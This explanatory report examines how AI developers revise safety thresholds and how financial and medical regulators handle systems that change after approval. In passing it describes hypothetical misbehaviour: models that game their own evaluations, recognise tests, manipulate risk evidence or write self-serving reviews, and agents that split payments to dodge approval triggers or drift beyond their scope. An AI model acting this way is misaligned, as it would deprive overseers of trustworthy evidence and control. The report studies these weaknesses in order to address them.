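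The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. According to The Decoder, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decisions.

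### How people have changed the rules

People, rather than AI systems, made the largest public change to a developer's safety policy so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

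Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

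Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, objected that the new version of Anthropic's policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so the company dropped the commitment before it was tested.

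A year earlier, OpenAI had said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues more broadly that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide and contains almost nothing about the tests. The four conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met three of them, and outsiders can verify only the announcement. The clause also makes OpenAI's standard depend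 partly on what its rivals do. If several developers had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards a little after the others did, much as Calder's alert followed its own recent average.

### One threshold in five versions

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its policy's threshold for automated AI research. The history is in the policy's change log and on a web page about the policy's updates (Anthropic, 2026).

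| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split it into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Described the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
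| 3.4 | July 2026 | Clarified that constant or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI |

The April change shows how much a definition can matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-reports are informal and probably too high. Even so, Anthropic would almost certainly be past its threshold if the threshold were read as referring to productivity, whereas the speed of progress in the models themselves had only about doubled.

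According to the web page, neither April clarification significantly changed the substance of the policy, but the policy's own log records "some substantive changes" to make the threshold fit what Anthropic had meant. Readers had pointed out the ambiguity, and the clearer definition is reasonable, but Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach.

The July version sets two ways to cross the threshold. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect progress at twice the past rate, if AI has plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. The past rate is the higher of the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models.

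### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. An outside evaluator used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

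METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold.

When a result is this close to the threshold, very small choices can change which side it falls on. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index of test scores and now gain 19.7, a factor of 1.97. If an analyst drops one unusual old model from the history and the past rate falls to 9.8 points, the factor rises above 2, to 2.01. Both versions of the history might be defensible, and neither would require a change to the policy.

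More careful arithmetic would not settle the question either. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of two, so somebody has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. A policy could settle this in advance, for example by treating the threshold as crossed whenever the interval includes it.

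Several of Anthropic's other commitments depend on this threshold. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses it. Both promises to delay development apply only to highly capable models, and so does the requirement for a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. If an error kept the measured speed-up below two, the review most likely to expose that error would not be required. Anthropic invited METR in anyway, which counts in its favour, but the policy did not require it to.

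Anthropic's case resembles in some ways that of JPMorgan, which escaped a limit by changing the measure, but Anthropic logged and explained each revision, and the July wording did not exempt a real doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' work and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

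### What models now do in safety work

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, disclosed that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. This is useful work, but it meant the model was changing software that would produce its own test results.

Models have since taken on more of the company's programming. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to the August risk report as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for test code, but people probably no longer write all of it by hand.

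Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A second reader can catch gaps in an argument, and a model that had read all the evidence might catch more than a tired colleague would. But the review by itself is a weak check on whether Claude is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model could also write a reassuring review.

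Anthropic has also begun to automate the search for weaknesses in its safeguards. It pays outsiders who find ways to trick the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all these outsiders combined. By October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded the goal as complete, nearly three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the results of bounty programmes that ran from April to September. This kind of result is easier to verify than a grader's opinion, because a person who tricks a filter can demonstrate the trick to anyone. The outside programmes are still worth paying for, because an automated system could miss whole types of attack that nobody has tried yet.

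The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, along with more detailed reviews.

### A model that rates its own company's automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings.

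Even a rating model that is usually right can distort a share like this. Suppose Claude actually leads 200 of 1,000 tasks, or 20%, and the rating model is right 90% of the time. It correctly identifies 180 of the 200, but also wrongly credits Claude with 80 of the other 800, so the reported total is 260, or 26%. The errors don't cancel out because the rating model can wrongly credit Claude on 800 tasks but can miss its lead on only 200.

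February's figure is evidence against an error this large, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of all other tasks would have reported at least 10% that month too. This holds only if Anthropic used an equally accurate rater for both months and the tasks were comparable. If it switched to a newer model as the rater between the two months, part of the rise could come from the switch. Using the same rater for both months would separate a change in Claude's share of the work from a change in the rater. Calder's monthly rerun of old applications would make the same kind of separation for its lending software.

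### How a result could shift without an amendment

Changing a safety test can change what a written threshold means, even if nobody edits the threshold. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves at least half of 40 dangerous tasks. Its model solves 20, which meets the threshold. An AI agent then reviews the test for faults and reports that two tasks contained accidental hints. The developer removes both. Because the model had solved them, its score falls to 18 out of 38, or 47%, and the policy no longer requires the safeguards.

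The agent may be right about the hints. But if it looked for faults only among the tasks the model solved, it could only lower the score. A task the model failed because of a broken file would still count as a failure. Calder's corrections were uneven in the same way, because staff reversed only the decisions that drew complaints. A fair review would examine all 40 tasks without knowing which the model had solved.

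Scoring rules can change how dangerous a model appears. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will usually fail a test that allows only one, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A patient attacker could make many attempts, so a rule that counts only the first makes the model look much less dangerous than it is. Someone could introduce that rule while tidying up slow test code, perhaps to reduce computing costs.

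In October 2024 Anthropic reported similar lapses, made by people rather than AI. Some earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic had also replaced the test tasks named in its policy with others, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It believed that the new tasks were better and that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by making the policy more flexible and tracking compliance more carefully.

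Safeguards can also lapse unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters relating to chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. The written requirement stayed in force the whole time.

The same post says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that its models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Without useful tests, staff have to rely more on judgment. Anthropic had already written in February that ruling out the research threshold for Opus 4.6 required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A persuasive analysis written by a model could have the most influence when assessments are subjective.

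No AI model is publicly known to have changed a developer's safety threshold. Anthropic made all the revisions in its log through its formal process, and it attributes them there to people's discussions and readers' comments. The routes described above are plausible, and the 2024 lapses show that tests can change without an amendment, but the known examples so far involve staff.

### Graders that favour their own family

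Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. The grader may score answers from its own family of models too highly, since those models share its style and may miss the same problems.

Early measurements found signs that models favour their own text when they act as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm a general bias because the differences were small and the data limited. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising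 its own text, the more it favoured that text.

These models are now old, and the studies covered general answers and summaries, not safety tests. The studies show that the problem is real enough to check for, but not how large it is in the graders developers use today.

The bias is dangerous in tests of behaviour, because a generous grader makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer will release a model only if no more than 2% of its answers are harmful, and 10 of 200 test answers (5%) are. If the grader misses six of the ten, it reports a rate of 2% and the model passes. The bias is less dangerous in tests of capability, where it makes the model look more able than it is and leads the developer to add safeguards too early.

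The developer could mix 100 answers that people have already judged harmful into the set being graded, some written by models from the grader's own family and some by other models, and compare how many of each the grader misses. This would reveal more than marking a random sample by hand, because a sample of 50 answers would contain only two or three harmful ones on average.

A grader from another company would not belong to the same family as the model it grades, but it may share many of the blind spots of the developer's own grader. Most of the models that marked Thailand's bar exam had many blind spots in common, so two graders could agree and both be wrong.

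Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and can deceive well, developers seriously consider whether the models have manipulated the key evidence. This would be a worse problem than bias. The August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Even a perfectly fair grader would give a good mark to a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

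### Outside evaluators

The main check on this is an outside reviewer who can see the evidence. METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in October 2025, and in early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with METR's revised review.

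Reviewers' access has varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The three METR researchers who wrote it call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who read only the report can find a weak argument in it, but they can't discover that a grader missed six answers out of ten.

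METR had much more access for its study of the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its AI, and interviewing staff. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

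Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, since a public guide to faster AI development would increase the risk that METR was there to assess. The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's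 alone.

Anthropic's written rules for formal outside reviews are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it had not done so for the August report. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. Until July the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic now considers some of the material too sensitive for that.

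In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started work by November, and he wants a law to require them, along with testing and audits. The arrangement is new and voluntary. Its value will depend on whether evaluators can rerun tests with their own graders, read the discarded test items and see who changed the scoring code, none of which they could do from a finished report.

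Evaluators also need time. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An investigation as deep as METR's, which took 11 weeks (77 days), could fit into the longer period but not into 14 days. Embedded evaluators who already know the systems should be faster. The wait Amodei describes covers only work on capabilities, so a new model could presumably still start grading safety tests on its first day.

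## Rules for systems that change after approval

AI developers write most of their own safety rules and can amend them. By contrast, medical device makers and European banks that use their own risk models must apply to a public authority before making certain changes. Software that keeps changing is awkward for these authorities because requiring an application for every update delays improvements, but if none is required, the approved product can gradually become a different one.

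Three questions help in assessing any rule for systems that change after approval: may a system change its own limits, does anyone test the accumulated effect of many changes, and who must approve the changes? US medical device law is clearest on these questions. Financial supervisors have so far largely left firms that use AI agents to decide all three for themselves.

### Medical software with a pre-approved plan

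The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that developers retrain on new scans every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its original marketing application and can make the changes the plan covers without applying again. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

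Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain:

1. A description of the planned modifications. They should be few and specific enough to test.
2. The methods for developing, testing and releasing them. These include where new data will come from, how retraining works and what score an update must reach.
3. An assessment of their impact. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, then considers how the modifications affect each other and what they do in combination.

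Tarn, an invented company, sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The FDA clears a version that detects 87% of strokes and correctly passes 89% of healthy patients. Tarn's plan allows it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from more hospitals. Tarn may release an update only if it at least matches both figures on test scans that the developers have kept out of the training data.

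| What Tarn wants to do | Does the plan cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that scores 88% and 90% | Yes | Tarn records the test and releases the update |
| Release a retrained version that scores 85% and 91% | No, it fails the test | The old version stays in use |
| Flag brain tumours as well as strokes | No, this is a new use | New application |
| Lower the required score for strokes to 84% | No, this changes the plan itself | New application |

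Tarn's required scores are the ones the FDA originally accepted, so small losses can't add up over many updates. In the earlier example, each update was compared only with the version before it, and ten updates took a scanner from 87% and 89% to 77.5% and 79.5%. Under Tarn's plan, the first of those ten would have failed. Tarn could also require each update to score close to the current version, so that later updates can't undo all the gains of a much-improved one.

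US law also fixes the reference point when one company compares its product with another's. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. A rival that compares its software with Tarn's must use the version that the FDA cleared, not a later one that Tarn updated under its plan. Otherwise each company could use a slightly worse product for comparison than the last company did.

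A fixed pass mark still depends on a good test. If Tarn's test set contains 400 strokes, a faulty update that detects only 85% of strokes in practice has about a one in seven chance of scoring 87% or more by luck. With 1,600 strokes, the chance falls to about one in 70. Tarn also marks its own test and gains from passing it, which makes it important that the FDA examined the method carefully at the start.

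The FDA's guidance covers updates that software installs automatically as well as those that staff release. A device may therefore change itself only within the plan, and it may not change the plan. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* says the benefit to manufacturers is that they avoid seeking a separate authorisation for each significant change. The FDA approves the plan once, and the manufacturer's staff then approve each update. Aave's risk agents have a similar delegated authority, but their limits depend on how far an update moves a number, whereas Tarn's depend on how well an update works.

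### When a bank must ask before changing a capital model

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses don't immediately fall on depositors. Riskier loans need more capital. Large banks in the EU may estimate the risk with their own models if their supervisor agrees. Lower estimates free money for other uses, so a bank always has a reason to prefer them, much as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did.

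Suppose a bank has €1 billion of mortgages and its model gives them an average risk weight of 50%. The mortgages count as €500 million of risk-weighted loans, and at a capital requirement of 8% the bank needs €40 million of capital. If a new version of the model lowers the average weight to 42%, the risk-weighted amount falls by 16% to €420 million, and the bank needs €33.6 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts such changes by their effect. These are its size thresholds for credit models:

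| Effect of one change on risk-weighted loans | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A cut of 15% or more for the loans the model covers, or of 1.5% or more for the whole bank | Get the supervisor's approval first |
| A cut of 5% to 15% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor beforehand |
| Anything smaller | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

The 16% cut would need approval. If the new average weight were 44%, the cut would be 12%, and notification would be enough unless it lowered the whole bank's figure by 1.5%. Only cuts count towards the thresholds, so a bank can make its model stricter without reaching them. Marín and Chaudhary proposed a similar principle for AI agents, under which software may tighten a limit by itself but needs a person to loosen it.

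Some changes need approval whatever their size. For example, the annex to the European Commission's regulation includes changes in how a bank assigns loans to its rating systems. This matters because a change of method can have a small effect today and a large one after the economy changes.

The regulation also forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and requires them to choose the stricter category when they are unsure how to classify a change. Few other laws deal so directly with small changes that accumulate.

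The ban on splitting a change doesn't stop separate changes from adding up, though. A bank could change one fairly small model four times, cutting the risk-weighted amount by 14% each time and by 45% in total. If staff had planned the four changes as one project, splitting them would break the rule. If each had its own reason, such as a data correction one year and a better formula the next, they would count as separate changes, and none would reach the 15% threshold. A cumulative cap measured from the last approved model would catch both cases.

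With human modellers, a supervisor can look for the project plan or email that links the changes. An AI agent that proposes an improvement every week may never have planned to split a larger change, and each proposal would come with its own justification. The supervisor would still receive the notifications and could add up the figures, but the regulation sets no threshold for the total.

Recalibration leaves a larger gap. The regulation's preamble excludes the ongoing alignment of models to their data, as long as the bank follows the methods its supervisor approved. The exclusion makes sense, because a bank would otherwise have to file papers every time it added a year of defaults. But an approved method can produce very different estimates from new data. If a run of good years lowered the average risk weight from 50% to 42%, the effect on capital would be the same as in the first example,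 but the thresholds would not apply. Other EU rules require banks to compare predicted defaults with actual ones at least once a year, so they should eventually find an error.

### Fewer approvals in the 2026 revision

In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, published its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). Under the draft, many changes of method that now need approval would only need notification. Banks would still need prior approval for fundamental changes to the definition of default, for redeveloped models and for basic changes in how they quantify risk. The European Commission has to adopt the draft before it becomes law.

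There is a good case for requiring approval for fewer changes. Supervisors have limited staff, and a bank that waits a year for approval of a better model uses a worse one in the meantime. With fewer applications, supervisors should also be able to read each one properly. Calder's chief risk officer doesn't review every change of 1% for the same reason.

JPMorgan's experience is a reason for caution about relying on notification. The bank told its US regulator to expect a 44% reduction in the Chief Investment Office's reported risk, and the regulator did not step in. A cut that large would be far above the EU's 15% threshold for credit models. A duty to get approval would at least have required someone at the regulator to approve it, whereas a notification can go unread. Supervisors who receive more notifications and fewer applications will therefore need a way to identify the important ones.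 They could start by adding up the effect of successive changes to each model, which would take little effort.

### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, extends far beyond banking. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

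Under the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documents.

This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most high-risk uses, including lending, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no authority has to agree to the list of planned changes. The provider also decides how broadly to describe them. A company that sells a scoring model to lenders could document a monthly recalibration that must not change anyone's estimated chance of default by more than a tenth, or it could write only that it will recalibrate the model "in response to economic conditions".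 The second description would cover almost any change. A regulator could challenge it as too vague, but probably only after the changes had taken effect.

The definition refers to a single change and sets no test for the combined effect of several. One could argue that the tenth small change affects compliance even if the first nine did not, since a system has to meet the requirements the whole time it is on the market. To show this, somebody would have to compare the current system with the one the provider originally assessed. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which would supply some of the data for that comparison.

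### US guidance that leaves out AI agents

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which was JPMorgan's main regulator in 2012, replaced its guidance on model risk, jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC (2026) described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

The new guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it (OCC, 2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. General laws on sound banking still apply, but a small bank that lends through Upstart's model has a lot of freedom to decide how closely to check a recalibration.

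The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, as Quartz (2026) reported. For a bank in Calder's position, it would cover the statistical model that estimates defaults but not an agent with permission to change the cut-off applied to those estimates, even though the agent could do more damage in much less time.

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, explains why the 2011 guidance is hard to apply to AI agents. Under that guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If one agent at Calder reads payslips, a second calculates what applicants can afford and a third proposes changes to the cut-off, a mistake about overtime pay could end up in the lending policy even though a validator had passed each agent separately.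 The article also cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature way of governing them.

The three agencies knew about the omission and planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". Quartz reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention.

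### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its bank examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the US government's term for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had yet issued a framework specifically for AI.

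The framework creates no new requirements, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The law firms that have written about it still advise banks to read it closely, because examiners will probably ask questions based on it.

The main principle in the OCC (2026) text is that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences of a failure increase. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is sensible, because spreadsheets at JPMorgan and simple averaging in Robodebt caused so much damage.

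Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools under human control that don't expose customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that examiners may consider whether a decision can be reversed and whether anyone can trace how the system reached it. The framework doesn't set fixed controls for any tier.

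An agent that changes Calder's cut-off by itself would clearly belong in Tier 1. An agent that only recommends changes for an employee to sign is harder to classify. If the employee approves every recommendation, it has the same effect on lending as the first agent, although it looks safer because a person is formally in control.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An examiner checking this would ask Calder how many proposals each employee reviews in a day and how many they reject.

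The framework also covers drift, but it sets no figure for how much accumulated change is too much, so each bank has to choose its own. Steptoe notes that checking a system once may not be enough if model updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour. The National Law Review lists "scope drift" among the topics for examiners, meaning that a system gradually takes on uses beyond its approved purpose.

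Another of its themes is the kill switch, a way to stop an agent that is acting incorrectly. This is valuable in a sudden failure but does little about a cut-off that rises by 1% a week, because no single week's rise would make anyone think of using it.

### No separate risk appetite for AI

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. A bad loan costs the same whether a person or an agent approved it, so it makes sense to count both against the same limit on credit losses. A board that approved a separate "AI risk appetite" might also end up with a statement too vague to turn into a number.

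The disadvantage is that losses from one cause can be spread over several limits. Suppose an agent at a bank misreads applicants' incomes. Credit losses rise by $2 million, compensation to customers by $1 million and the cost of correcting files by $800,000. If each increase stays within its limit, no alert is triggered, and no report shows that a single agent cost the bank $3.8 million. The OCC suggests its framework may help banks trace how AI affects different kinds of risk, but it specifically avoids requiring them to add up the total. A bank could solve most of the problem by recording which system contributed to each loss.

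The OCC calls the framework a living document and intends to update it regularly. The agency discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote doesn't describe how much of the text the AI wrote or what the reviewer changed.

### When an agent must ask a person

In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its 12 practices for AI, which are also non-binding. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets firms, had responded to the June draft by asking for broad principles instead of detailed prescriptions, and the final practices are mostly broad principles.

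InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB wants the strength of human oversight to depend on how important and risky a use is and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB also wants firms to set specific conditions that trigger a request for human approval, and to assess each use at the outset and again later. The later assessment would give a firm a chance to notice that an agent has gone beyond its original job.

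As an example of a trigger, the June draft mentioned human approval for financial transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A threshold for single transactions has the same weakness as a per-step cap. If an agent needs approval for payments above £10,000, it can still pay a supplier £45,000 in five instalments of £9,000 without approval. It might do this simply because smaller payments go through faster. A firm could borrow the EU's ban on splitting and count all payments to one recipient within a month as a single payment.

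The same approach would work for changes to rules. Calder could require its agent to ask a person before any of the following:

- a change that takes the cut-off more than 10% from its last approved value, counting all earlier changes
- any reduction in a control standard, such as the share of payslips that staff check
- the reuse of a new reading of the law that no lawyer has approved

The triggers are themselves control standards, so they belong in software that the agent can't change. Under the FSB's practices, the board and senior management are responsible for keeping AI use in line with the firm's risk appetite, PYMNTS reports. Approving these triggers would be a concrete way to do that.

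The FSB also dropped the draft's instruction to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The Star reported that firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to agents. Comparing agents to employees has some practical value, because a new employee gets a job description, limited access and a manager, and an agent should have all three.

Agents differ from employees in their motives and judgment. A loan officer whose manager asks for more lending understands that this doesn't include rewriting the lending policy, and she risks her job if she does it anyway. The final version tells firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA. An agent may also change almost entirely overnight when its supplier replaces the model, which doesn't happen with an employee.

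### How the texts compare

The first three texts in this table are law or are based directly on it. The other three are guidance that firms may depart from.

| Text | May a system change its own limits? | Does it test accumulated change? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | It may update itself within the plan but not change the plan | Yes, the manufacturer assesses the combined effect in advance | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer approves each update |
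| EU regulation on capital models | Silent on systems that change themselves; recalibration by approved methods is exempt | Partly, through the ban on splitting; no threshold for separate changes | The supervisor for material changes, the bank for the rest |
| EU AI Act | It may make changes that the provider planned and documented | No explicit test | Usually the provider itself |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents |
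| OCC examiner framework | The bank decides what a system may do | Raises drift, but sets no figure | The bank |
| FSB practices | The firm decides, with triggers for human approval | Repeated assessment, but no set test | The firm, under its board's oversight |

Guidance on agents is weakest where agents have the most freedom, partly because banks have only recently begun to give them real work. The FDA, by contrast, has dealt with changing devices for decades. Detailed rules written now could also be wrong, and a bad one might last as long as the EU's regulation on capital models, which took 12 years to reach its current revision.

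### Whether human review can keep pace

The most common objection to these rules is that people are too slow. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that agents act much faster than people change the policies that govern them. He asked an executive at a global bank whether the bank could instantly adjust an agent's powers when circumstances changed. The executive replied only that the question was difficult and needed more analysis.

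Human review is also expensive, so a bank under pressure to cut costs will look for savings there first. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the AI model's processing. Suppose 1,000 conversations cost £100, of which £72 pays for people to check them. If people checked only one conversation in four, the checking would cost £18 and the total would fall to £46.

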